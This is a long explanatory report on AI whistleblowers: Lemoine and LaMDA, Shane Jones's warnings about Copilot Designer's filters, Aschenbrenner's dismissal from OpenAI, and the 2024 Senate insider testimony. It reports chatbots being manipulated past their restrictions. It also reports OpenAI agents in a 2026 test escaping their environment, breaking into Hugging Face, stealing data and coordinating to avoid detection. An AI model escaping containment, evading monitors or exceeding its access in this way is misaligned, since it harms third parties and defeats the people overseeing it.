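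Lemoine told TechTarget that he had used emotional manipulation to get LaMDA to do things its developers thought impossible. This claim has held up better than his claim that LaMDA was sentient. Users have since talked many chatbots out of their restrictions in similar ways, and developers now routinely test for this. He also said his evidence had made Google more cautious about developing LaMDA, though his word is the only support for this.

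Mitchell predicted in 2022 that more people would come to see consciousness in such systems. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he expected the same when an interviewer asked him about Lemoine the following spring (Fortune, 2023). Many others have since become convinced that chatbots are conscious, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has warned about it, according to a later caption to Prater's *Google's AI chatbot—sentient and similar to 'a kid that happened to know physics'* (2022). Suleyman argued in 2025 that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious. Anthropic took a different approach that year. It began research into the possible welfare of its models and let some of them end persistently abusive conversations, while stressing that it did not know whether they had any moral status. Scholars have no agreed test for consciousness in AI. Because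 a model can learn to talk about feelings from human writing, some scholars, including Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, now compare how a system works with what scientific theories of consciousness require.

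## What did a Microsoft engineer's letters about an image generator achieve?

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, began warning in December 2023 that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, was unsafe for the public. Anyone could check his claims by typing a few words into it. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. Within two days, Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts he had complained about, but it left the product on the market. Jones kept his job, and there is no public sign that a regulator acted.

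### How the product filtered images

Copilot Designer, formerly Bing Image Creator, made pictures from written prompts. Microsoft ran the product, but OpenAI had trained DALL-E 3, the model that generated the pictures. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and had an observer on its board.

Image generators of this kind usually have two filters. A prompt filter checks the user's request before the model draws anything, and refuses it if it contains a forbidden term or if a classifier, a program trained to recognize unacceptable requests, flags it. An output filter checks the finished picture and withholds any that is unacceptable. OpenAI told GeekWire that it used both in its own products. It also said that it had removed the most explicit sexual and violent content from DALL-E 3's training data, and that ChatGPT declined requests that asked for a public figure by name.

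A prompt filter cannot catch harmful content that the model adds when responding to a harmless request. An output filter can, but it may miss kinds of harmful picture that its developers did not train it to recognise. Making either filter stricter also blocks more harmless requests.

Jones thought filters alone were not enough. He wanted OpenAI to start by removing harmful content from the training data and probably to retrain the model. But he also told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of Copilot Designer's problems (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). If he was right about ChatGPT, Microsoft could have fixed much of what he found by improving its own filters, without waiting for a new model.

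### From a closed ticket to a deleted post

Jones, who did not work on Copilot Designer, tested it in his spare time and, by his account, found a vulnerability that let users get around some of DALL-E 3's safeguards. On 1 December 2023 he told his managers, who asked him to file a report in Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The team handling the report replied the same day that it was closing the case because it monitored threats to Microsoft's network and user accounts, and the problem did not seem to affect either. It said he should try OpenAI's website.

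He reported the problem to OpenAI through its website on 9 December and heard nothing. On 14 December he posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, urging it to suspend DALL-E 3 immediately. He wrote that the vulnerability allowed users to create "disturbing, violent images" and that nobody had fixed it. He also told Microsoft about the post.

Jones describes the company's reaction in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), his March letter to the board, to which he attached the earlier letters. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete the post immediately and would email its reasons. He deleted the post and repeatedly asked for an explanation over the following month, but the email never came.

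Microsoft did not explain the demand in its statements to GeekWire. It may have had a good reason, such as thinking that Jones had gone public too soon. Security researchers commonly give a company weeks or months to fix a flaw before announcing it, and Jones had given OpenAI five days, though he did not publish the technique. But if that was the reason, the lawyers could have told him. Jones suspected that Microsoft wanted to avoid bad press. Because he never learned whether the lawyers had passed his letter on, he also wondered whether they had kept a safety warning from the board of a nonprofit in which Microsoft had a commercial interest.

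### The letter to Congress and the companies' denials

In late January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members commonly used Microsoft Designer, among other tools. Microsoft said it was unclear where the images had come from but that it had strengthened its safety systems "out of extreme caution".

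On 30 January Jones wrote to Washington state's two senators, Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith, and the state's attorney general, Bob Ferguson. He wrote that the Swift images were the kind of abuse he had warned about, and that Microsoft had tried to silence him. He asked them to look into image generators and the companies behind them. He also wanted the government to create a system for reporting AI risks, with protection for employees who used it. In February he met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

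Microsoft and OpenAI both denied that Jones had found a way past their safeguards. Microsoft said it had investigated and confirmed that his techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image generators. OpenAI said the same of its own systems and that it had investigated as soon as it received the report. Microsoft also said it had recommended that Jones use its internal channels so that it could test his concerns "before escalating it publicly".

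Jones answered that he had used those channels on 1 December, and quoted the message that closed his case. Microsoft then added to its statement that it had encouraged him to report to OpenAI because his concern was about an OpenAI product, and that a senior product leader had passed on his feedback. The revised statement fits his account better than the first version.

The dispute over the technique is harder to settle, because neither side has published enough detail for anyone else to test it. Jones and Microsoft may also have meant different things by a bypass. If a picture was disturbing but not of a kind the filter was set to block, Jones could have produced it without defeating anything. Another user also reported a problem. In late December the artist Josh McDuffie showed that certain prompts could get Copilot Designer to depict the mutilated heads of well-known politicians, according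 to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). McDuffie said he had been reporting this to Microsoft for weeks without an answer. His example does not prove that Jones's technique worked, but it makes Microsoft's general confidence in its filters less convincing.

There is also no evidence that whoever made the Swift images used the vulnerability Jones had found. The images showed that people were abusing image generators in the way he feared, which is a weaker point than his letter suggested.

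### What ordinary prompts produced

By February Jones was focusing on a different problem, which did not depend on any special technique. On 14 February he posted on an internal Microsoft forum, asking the company to withdraw Copilot Designer temporarily. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told NBC "we have to act" when asked about the Swift images, and Jones quoted this back to him. By Jones's count the post received more than 70,000 views.

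Jones's best example was the prompt "car accident". Copilot Designer had responded with pictures of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car, and of other women in lingerie sitting on the bonnet or walking past. Jones pointed out that OpenAI had described a similar tendency to add sexual content unprompted in DALL-E 3's system card, an October 2023 document about the model's testing and risks. The passage he quoted concerns an early version of the model, so it shows that OpenAI knew of the problem, while his own pictures are the evidence that the problem survived in the released product.

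The prompt "pro choice" produced images of a demon about to eat an infant and of a drill-like device being used on a baby. A request for teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles produced what Jones called "endless images" of children with realistic weapons. Other pictures showed underage drinking and drug use, or used Disney characters, for example by showing Elsa from *Frozen* in front of bombed buildings in Gaza. Jones sent the board a link to more than 200 examples. He acknowledged that the product was fairly good at detecting widespread gun violence and blood.

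CNBC, which broke the story of the March letters, also tried the tool. Windows Central reported that CNBC generated similar images, and Higgins (2024), in *Microsoft AI engineer raises concerns over image generation tech*, wrote that it had confirmed the abortion-related ones. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* notes that CNBC had either received the Disney pictures from Jones or created them itself. The writer, Avram Piltch, ran his own tests on the day of the letters and got an image of an Elsa-branded pistol. He also found that the prompt "Jewish boss" repeatedly produced antisemitic stereotypes, a problem Jones had not mentioned. One image showed a man with pointed ears and an evil grin beside a monkey.

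In these tests, other people quickly got comparable results, which confirms that Jones had not invented or simply cherry-picked his examples. The tests do not show how often an ordinary user would see such a picture. Jones gave no rate either, so two hundred bad images could come from a thousand attempts or from a hundred thousand.

People can also disagree about how bad the images were. Axios' *Whistleblowers call out AI's flaws* (2024) observed that some seemed less dangerous than others and that many resembled pictures easy to find on social media or search engines. That is a fair point about the party scenes but a weaker one about the prompt "car accident", because a child who typed those words would not have been looking for a woman in underwear, and Microsoft's Android app was rated "E for Everyone".

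### The letters of 6 March

Jones had asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. When the company refused, he suggested adding a warning and changing the app's rating to "Mature 17+". By his account, Microsoft did neither and kept advertising Copilot, including during the Super Bowl, with the slogan "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device."

In his letter to FTC chair Lina Khan, he accused Microsoft of marketing the tool as safe for children while knowing it was not. He asked the agency to help educate the public, especially parents and teachers, and to work with companies on disclosing risks. He did not ask for a penalty or an order to withdraw the product. CNN reported that he also posted the letter on LinkedIn.

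He also wrote to the Microsoft board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, chaired by Penny Pritzker, and requested three inquiries. The first would examine whether the legal department had interfered with OpenAI's board by making him delete his post. The second would examine management's decision to keep selling products with known risks and no warning, and the third would examine how Microsoft handled reports about AI safety.

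Jones's third request, which may have been the most useful, was for a process for reporting AI problems similar to the well-developed one Microsoft already had for security flaws. Jones wrote that Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that forwarded to five employees. People who wrote to it received no tracking number or promised reply date. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not pass reports about the product on to the product team. In December, the security team had closed Jones's own report as outside its remit, and no other team took it over.

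Microsoft said it appreciated Jones's "effort in studying and testing our latest technology" and again recommended its internal channels. It told Axios that it had dedicated teams for finding safety problems and that Jones belonged to none of them. This was true, but it did not address his examples. His not being on those teams also makes his complaint about reporting more important, since an employee outside them needs a working way to reach them.

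### What Microsoft changed

By 8 March, Copilot Designer was refusing the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), according to The Decoder, which drew on CNBC's reporting. It also refused to show teenagers or children playing assassins with assault rifles. Users who entered a blocked prompt now saw a warning that further violations "may lead to automatic suspension of your access", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*.

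Microsoft told CNBC that it was "continuously monitoring, making adjustments and putting additional controls in place", and did not credit Jones. Given the timing, the publicity very likely prompted the changes. Jones had told the company about the images of armed teenagers before his February post, in which he wrote that the problem "still is not fixed", and Microsoft fixed it within two days of the news coverage.

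The changes were narrow, and the tool still produced images of Disney characters and violent car crashes. Blocking a phrase is quick, but it works only for phrases that a company can do without. Microsoft could ban "pro choice" without losing much, although the ban also stopped people making harmless posters for either side of the abortion debate. It could hardly ban "car accident", so it needed a better output filter or a better model to stop the violent crash images. The new notice was also an odd answer to Jones, whose main complaint was that the tool produced harmful pictures for people who had not asked for them.

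The reported changes did not include a new age rating or a general warning to parents. Microsoft also kept the product online, whereas Google had recently taken Gemini's generation of images of people offline after complaints about historically inaccurate pictures. AIWI counts the safety updates and "a public acknowledgement from OpenAI" among the results of the case. Counting the acknowledgement seems generous, because OpenAI acknowledged receiving the engineer's report but said it was wrong.

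The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter and declined to comment further. It does not usually announce investigations, so it may have looked into the matter without disclosing it. Washington's attorney general and the Senate committee appear to have taken no action, and it is unclear whether Microsoft's board opened any of the three inquiries.

Cox (2026), in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts*, reported from internal documents that contractors reviewing Microsoft Copilot users' prompts and uploaded pictures still encounter many requests for sexual images. These users ask for such images deliberately, so this is a different problem from the one Jones stressed.

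### Why did Jones keep his job?

Jones still worked at Microsoft two years after his letters, according to AIWI's list of cases, last updated in March 2026. Of the six whistleblowers named in the list, only Jones was still at the company he had criticised.

Microsoft has not said why it kept him. It probably helped that most of his evidence came from using a public product, which let him make his case without revealing model designs or customer data. He also told his managers about the LinkedIn letter and deleted it when they asked. He did reveal some internal matters, including the message that closed his case and the workings of the Office of Responsible AI, and a less tolerant employer might have called that a breach of confidentiality. Firing him soon after he wrote to Congress and the FTC would also have looked like retaliation, whether or not any statute protected his letters.

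## Why was Leopold Aschenbrenner fired from OpenAI?

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, gave members of the board a memo in which he called the company's security against spies "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI fired him in April 2024 and told staff that he had leaked information. He says the company told him it would only have warned him if he had not written the memo. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his departure. The memo probably played some part, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from Aschenbrenner.

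### A security memo and a planning document

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's new superalignment team in 2023. The team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, looked for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. While at OpenAI, Aschenbrenner wrote two documents that press reports often confuse. The main source for both is his June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who was already a friend.

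In the internal security memo, Aschenbrenner argued that OpenAI could not stop foreign actors from stealing its key algorithmic secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and senior managers, who mostly told him it was helpful, and later to the board members.

Aschenbrenner also wrote what he calls a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human brain can. He sent it to three researchers outside the company for comment, which OpenAI called a leak.

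NDTV conflated Aschenbrenner's security memo with the leaked planning document. It reported that OpenAI had explicitly given the leaked document as the reason for firing him, and supported this with his remark about the memo. Futurism instead reported that he attributed his firing to human resources' objection to the memo. In the interview, he said that both documents counted against him. Taking the memo to the board was internal escalation, while sending the planning document to outsiders could have breached his duty of confidentiality.

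### From the memo to the dismissal

By Aschenbrenner's account, a "major security incident" a few weeks after he first circulated the memo prompted him to send it to "a couple of board members". Within days he learned that OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy, apparently because the board had pressed them about security. A human resources official then gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo with the board. He says the official told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

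He admits that he "probably wasn't at [his] most diplomatic". The memo is unpublished, so outsiders cannot judge its tone or know what it proposed. US and California law would bar OpenAI from refusing to employ people because of their nationality, according to a New York Times article republished by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Human resources would therefore have had a serious reason to object if he had proposed restricting Chinese staff, but there is no evidence that he did.

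In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's support, fired chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days. Nearly all employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign, but Aschenbrenner did not. He thought the directors should probably go, but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them.

Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. Around April, a company lawyer took Aschenbrenner aside for a conversation that he says quickly became adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, how well OpenAI should protect AGI, and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing while the board was trying to remove Altman. Investigators spoke to some of his colleagues and searched his files and messages from his whole time at OpenAI. The company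 then fired him.

The Information first reported that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, a reasoning researcher who had also spent time on the safety team, for allegedly leaking. According to Silicon UK, the dismissals followed an internal investigation. The Information's source did not make clear what the two men had leaked. Gizmodo later wrote that they had leaked "to journalists", which does not match Aschenbrenner's account of sending a document to three researchers.

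Aschenbrenner had almost reached his "cliff", the date on which an employee's first shares vest. He says OpenAI still offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed a departure agreement, and he refused. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, describes this equity as vested, but by Aschenbrenner's account it was not. OpenAI was offering him equity he had not yet earned, whereas it had threatened to take away shares that Daniel Kokotajlo already had. Aschenbrenner recognised the difference and told Patel that such terms might be more acceptable in a severance agreement.

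### OpenAI's accusations

OpenAI has not published its case against Aschenbrenner, so most of what is known about it comes from him. He says that when he pressed the company to identify the confidential information in the planning document, it pointed to a line about preparing for AGI to arrive in 2027 or 2028. He had checked the document for sensitive material before sharing it and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document still contained a link to internal slides, but the outside researchers could not open the link.

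OpenAI had already announced that it wanted to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, within four years. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* pointed out that this made the timeline public information. The point is fair but not conclusive, because a research team's deadline differs from a company's private estimate of when AGI will arrive, and a competitor might have learned something from the estimate. Outsiders can't tell which of the two the document contained without seeing it.

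Aschenbrenner also says that OpenAI staff shared safety ideas with outside researchers "all the time". He sent the document from his work account, which suggests he didn't think he was leaking a secret. However, a common practice can still be against the rules, and a company may tolerate it until it has a reason not to. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers in a dispute over sharing information with outsiders.

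Aschenbrenner says OpenAI also accused him of being "unforthcoming" during the investigation because he could not at first remember who had received the document. He recalled only that he had discussed its ideas with some external researchers. He had spent one day on it more than six months earlier, so he could easily have forgotten. He also had little to gain by lying, since the company could check who had received it.

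The company's remaining complaint was about his policy conversations. He had told a few outside researchers, including someone at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project. He had thought OpenAI allowed its staff to discuss such general questions with others in the field. Investigators also cited a private message he had sent to a friendly colleague months before.

Some colleagues also considered him indiscreet because he had allegedly told Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had, according to a Fortune profile of Aschenbrenner (Goldman, 2025). Two people said they overheard this at a holiday party. Wang and Aschenbrenner both denied it, and Goldman writes that the allegation had nothing to do with his dismissal.

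### Did the memo cost him his job?

Aschenbrenner's most important claim is that OpenAI told him the memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". When Patel asked about this, Aschenbrenner said the company meant the formal warning he had already received over the memo. This claim is narrower than the headlines suggested. Employers often punish a second offence more severely, so OpenAI may have fired him for the planning document and counted the earlier warning against him. But if that warning was for going to the board, the memo was still part of why he was fired instead of warned again.

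OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. In July 2024 its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". Her statement did not address the formal warning or the remark he attributes to the company. Both sides may believe what they say. For example, managers may have thought they were punishing him for how he raised the issue, while he thought it was for raising it at all.

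If OpenAI wanted to get rid of Aschenbrenner because he was a critic, that would explain why a lawyer investigating a leak asked him about loyalty and the attempt to remove Altman, and why the company treated a document he had shared months earlier as so serious. It would not explain why Izmailov, who is not known to have complained about security, was fired too. It is also somewhat at odds with Aschenbrenner's promotion a few months before he was fired, although Sutskever, who had supported the promotion, presumably lost influence after Altman's return.

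A genuine leak investigation would explain the search of Aschenbrenner's files and the two dismissals, but not the questions about loyalty, if he has described them accurately, or why OpenAI considered this document serious enough to fire him over. The order of events is also unclear. He says investigators found the document when they went through his files, which sounds like a search for a pretext. But they also faulted him for not remembering who had received it, so they must have asked him about sharing it before they made their decision.

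Aschenbrenner has given a detailed account in which he admits some faults of his own. OpenAI has replied in more general terms. Its spokesperson denied that his concerns led to his departure and, Goldman reports, disagreed with "many of the claims" he had made about the company's security and how he came to leave, but did not give another version of the warning or the firing. On this evidence, the memo probably contributed to his dismissal. Still, he had an obvious interest in presenting himself as a whistleblower, and nobody else who was present has publicly confirmed what OpenAI told him. The company's records could settle much of this. The written warning would show what he had supposedly done wrong, the investigation file would show what started the inquiry, and disciplinary records would show whether other researchers had shared similar documents and kept their jobs.

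No such records appear to have emerged since. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought private messages and emails into a three-week trial in 2026, and that the judge dismissed his claims. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever confirms sending OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo, but it was his own, not Aschenbrenner's. Neither the trial coverage nor the deposition seems to have added evidence about the dismissal.

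In the Patel interview, Aschenbrenner also claimed that OpenAI's leaders had considered making governments bid against one another for AGI. A New Yorker investigation of Altman, discussed in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), later described a "country plan" that appears to be the same idea. This makes Aschenbrenner somewhat more credible about OpenAI's internal discussions, but it is not evidence of why the company fired him.

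### Was he right about security?

In July 2024 the Times revealed that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no ties to a foreign government.

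According to the Times, Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after this intrusion and alluded to it in the Patel interview. The dates make it doubtful that he meant the same incident. He says the incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, whereas OpenAI says it had dealt with the intrusion and told the board before he joined. His own account supports OpenAI's dates. An equity cliff usually comes after a year, so if he was just short of his in April 2024, he probably started no earlier than April 2023. According to a footnote to Patel's transcript, an item previously linked there was also not the incident he meant. He may have been referring to another breach that has never become public, or he may have misremembered the order of events.

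The known intrusion still supports part of the memo, because if one person could obtain OpenAI's technical secrets, a foreign intelligence service probably could have too. The intrusion does not show that anyone could have stolen the model weights, and OpenAI may have improved its security before Aschenbrenner wrote the memo. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, described weaknesses in its internal security to the US Senate in September 2024.

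People also disagreed about how much harm a theft could do. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in 2024 that the theft of her company's latest model would probably not be hugely harmful to society. Aschenbrenner was more worried about what thieves could do with the methods for building later, more powerful systems.

OpenAI rejected Aschenbrenner's description of its security, and its head of security, Matt Knight, said the company had begun investing in the area years before ChatGPT. By July 2024 OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee. Its members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, who also joined the board. There is no public evidence that the memo prompted either step.

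### The essay and the investment fund

Two months after OpenAI fired him, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He argued that more computing power and better methods were improving AI so predictably that AGI could arrive within a few years, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He expected the government to absorb the leading AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028. He also returned to the subject of his memo, calling for AI companies to protect their work as strictly as the military protects the B-21 bomber.

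The essays spread widely among investors and national security officials. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, called them "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read". Others told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had mostly packaged ideas already common inside AI companies. Some safety researchers felt he had turned their case for caution into a sales pitch.

Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, at the same time. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Some former colleagues suspected he had been preparing the project while still at OpenAI, though he has not said that the company accused him of this.

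The fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 and grew rapidly after that. In July 2026, its bets on AI companies lost value and its lenders demanded more collateral. Fortune (2026) reported that it sold much of its portfolio of public shares to Citadel, another investment firm. Estimates of its size before the crisis differ widely. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* gives a peak of $45 billion, citing CNBC. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* gives an earlier figure of more than $20 billion, citing the Financial Times.

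By November 2026 the fund managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments, and Aschenbrenner was considering raising more in 2027. About $5 billion of the fund was a stake in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. This large financial interest is a reason for caution about what he now says about OpenAI.

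## What did former insiders tell the US Senate in September 2024?

On 17 September 2024, four former insiders at leading technology companies testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee: William Saunders and Helen Toner from OpenAI, Margaret Mitchell from Google and David Evan Harris from Meta. Saunders made the most serious disclosure when he said that he and hundreds of colleagues could at times have stolen OpenAI's most advanced models. Much of the other testimony consisted of forecasts, policy advice or facts that newspapers had already reported. None of the four is publicly known to have suffered for testifying.

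### Testimony as a channel

The hearing, "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives", was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, had drafted a framework for a law that would license developers of high-risk AI. Executives including Sam Altman had testified at earlier hearings, and Hawley wanted to compare their promises with what people inside the companies had seen.

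A witness at a public hearing reaches legislators, journalists and the public at once. Hendrix (2024) published a lightly edited record of the hearing in *Transcript* the next day. The witnesses also submitted written statements, which let them choose their words carefully and get advice first. No company representative was on the panel to contradict them. The senators had chosen the witnesses and had bills to promote, so they were not neutral. Senator Dick Durbin replied "I was hoping you would say that" when Harris praised the Blumenthal–Hawley framework.

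Blumenthal swore the witnesses in, so they risked prosecution if they knowingly lied about anything important. Saunders's account of what he saw at OpenAI therefore deserves somewhat more weight than an unsworn podcast interview such as Aschenbrenner's. But an oath only deters lying, so it doesn't make a witness's sincere forecasts, or claims repeated from a newspaper, any more reliable.

It is less clear how far testimony protects a witness who reveals confidential material. Whistleblower laws mostly cover suspected lawbreaking, and little of what these four described was clearly illegal. Toner told Hawley that she would answer as far as she could "without breaching any confidentiality obligations". Her examples were incidents the press had already covered. As a former director, she told senators that she thought these incidents were typical of a wider problem, but she gave them few new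 facts. Saunders revealed more, though he described OpenAI's security weaknesses without technical detail.

### William Saunders on security and control

Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, first on its alignment team and then on the superalignment team that succeeded it. He resigned in February 2024 and later signed the "Right to Warn" letter, which he attached to the *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024).

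His main first-hand claim was that, for long periods, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers "bypass access controls" and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. When Blumenthal asked about incentives, he said OpenAI prized "research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they slowed researchers down.

Aschenbrenner had made a similar complaint in his memo to the board. This gives Saunders's account some support, though the two men had worked on the same team and may have influenced each other. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published the day before the hearing, was the nearest thing to a company reply. The company said it was expanding "internal information segmentation", which limits the information each employee can reach, and adding staff to its round-the-clock security teams. A company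 might take these steps because too many engineers had access, or to tighten controls that were already adequate. No public audit appears to have confirmed the vulnerabilities Saunders described.

Evidence from 2026 supports Saunders's broader complaint that security came second. That July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, which Mitchell had joined after Google. Casar (2026), a congressman who had questioned OpenAI about this, wrote to Altman that the company's answers revealed "significant security errors", including a badly isolated test environment. However, Saunders had warned that employees could take the models, which is a different weakness from models getting out on their own.

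He also testified that nobody knew how to keep AGI safe and under control. On the superalignment team, he said, "we had to figure it out as we went along". The team no longer existed by the time of the hearing. Saunders said its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Jan Leike, one of those leaders and Saunders's former manager, had made much the same complaint when he left, and Blumenthal read part of it aloud.

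In August 2024, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, had told senators about a pledge to devote 20% of the company's computing resources to safety research, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to US lawmakers’ concerns*. Altman wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the 20% would go to safety work "across the entire company". When OpenAI set up the superalignment team in July 2023, it had promised 20% of the computing power it then had specifically to the problem that team was working on. The later promise is easier to meet because OpenAI can count many other kinds of safety work. Neither promise contradicts Saunders, who was talking about what the researchers actually received.

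### How his forecasts have fared

Saunders thought it "plausible" that someone could build AGI in as little as three years. He was using OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. At the end of the hearing, he estimated a chance of 10% or more that something "catastrophically dangerous" would exist in about three years, but said it would probably take longer.

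The three years end in September 2027. AI agents now do software work that would take a skilled person days, so his forecast looks more reasonable than it did to many people in 2024. But the agents do not yet outperform people at most paid work. If 2027 passes without AGI or a catastrophe, that will not prove a 10% forecast wrong.

Saunders warned of AI systems "autonomously conducting cyberattacks", and a milder case than the catastrophic harm he had in mind occurred less than two years later. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) described how OpenAI's models, during a test, exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, found ways into Hugging Face's systems and stole data. OpenAI seemingly failed to notice in time to stop them.

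Saunders's warning that AI systems might hide misbehaviour until the company deployed them has also held up fairly well. In a letter to Altman, Blumenthal (2026) wrote that the agents in the Hugging Face case had coordinated to avoid detection, and that OpenAI itself called its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, "less monitorable". The agents hid what they were doing during a test, which confirmed that concealment is a practical problem but did not confirm the delayed deception Saunders described.

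Saunders testified that OpenAI's new system, o1, could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. He was relying on what the company and others had said about o1, because OpenAI announced it seven months after he resigned. He did have direct experience of how OpenAI tested earlier models, and he said the company had pioneered some of the tests but "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He feared that developers would miss more dangerous abilities in later systems, though no public disaster has yet confirmed this.

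### Helen Toner on what insiders believed

From 2021 until November 2023, Toner sat on the board of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI. She and other directors fired Altman that month, and she left when he returned, so she was hardly neutral about him. By the time of the hearing, she worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. She spoke mostly about the industry as a whole.

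*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) argued that the public had misunderstood how serious AI companies were about building AGI. Outsiders tended to treat it as science fiction or marketing, but inside companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic it was "an entirely serious goal". Many staff expected to reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Many of the same people thought it could be extremely dangerous. Toner quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at perhaps 10–25%.

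Toner knew many of these people, so she was a good witness to what they believed. Their beliefs did not prove that AGI was close, and she said she did not know how long there was to prepare. The gap she described has since narrowed. By September 2026, members of both houses of Congress were demanding that OpenAI explain how its agents had got out of control, which many of them would have considered science fiction two years earlier.

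She also wrote that she had learned on the board "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she meant, she gave two examples. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint deployment safety board to approve releases, but Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the safety board's approval. Later, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model with a voice assistant, the day before a Google event that might have upstaged the launch, and people inside OpenAI questioned whether it had done all the safety work it had promised.

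The India case is the stronger of the two. It happened while Toner was a director, and Microsoft first denied and then confirmed it, as Senator Warren and Representative Trahan noted in a letter to Altman. GPT-4o launched six months after Toner left the board, so she knew about the launch from other people.

Hawley asked Toner whether Altman had accurately described OpenAI's safety practices in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), given to the same subcommittee. Altman had said that OpenAI tested every new system extensively, brought in outside experts and ran "robust safety and monitoring systems". Toner replied that it was "possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way", but that what mattered was how much testing was enough and who decided. She said a company could claim extensive testing whether it involved its safety team when it first conceived a product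 or handed over the finished product a couple of weeks before launch. Her answer explains why outsiders learn so little from general assurances, though she stressed that she was not referring to a particular incident at OpenAI.

Hawley then asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. Toner said that depended on how fast OpenAI's research progressed. She had "serious concerns" if the company's most aggressive predictions came true, and was less worried if they didn't. AI has since advanced quickly enough that her more worrying scenario now applies.

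She was also sceptical of the argument that regulation would let China win. She wrote that Chinese companies faced regulation and economic problems of their own and were "far from being poised to overtake" the United States. American companies still had the strongest models in late 2026, but Congress did not adopt the rules she recommended, so this doesn't show how federal regulation would have affected that lead.

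### Margaret Mitchell on evaluation and promotion

Blumenthal told the panel that all of them had left their companies over safety concerns. This was wrong in Mitchell's case, because Google had fired her. She did not mention the dismissal or her dispute with the company in her prepared remarks. In her written statement, *Oversight of AI* (2024), she thanked Google executives for their "kindness and support" when she started the Ethical AI team.

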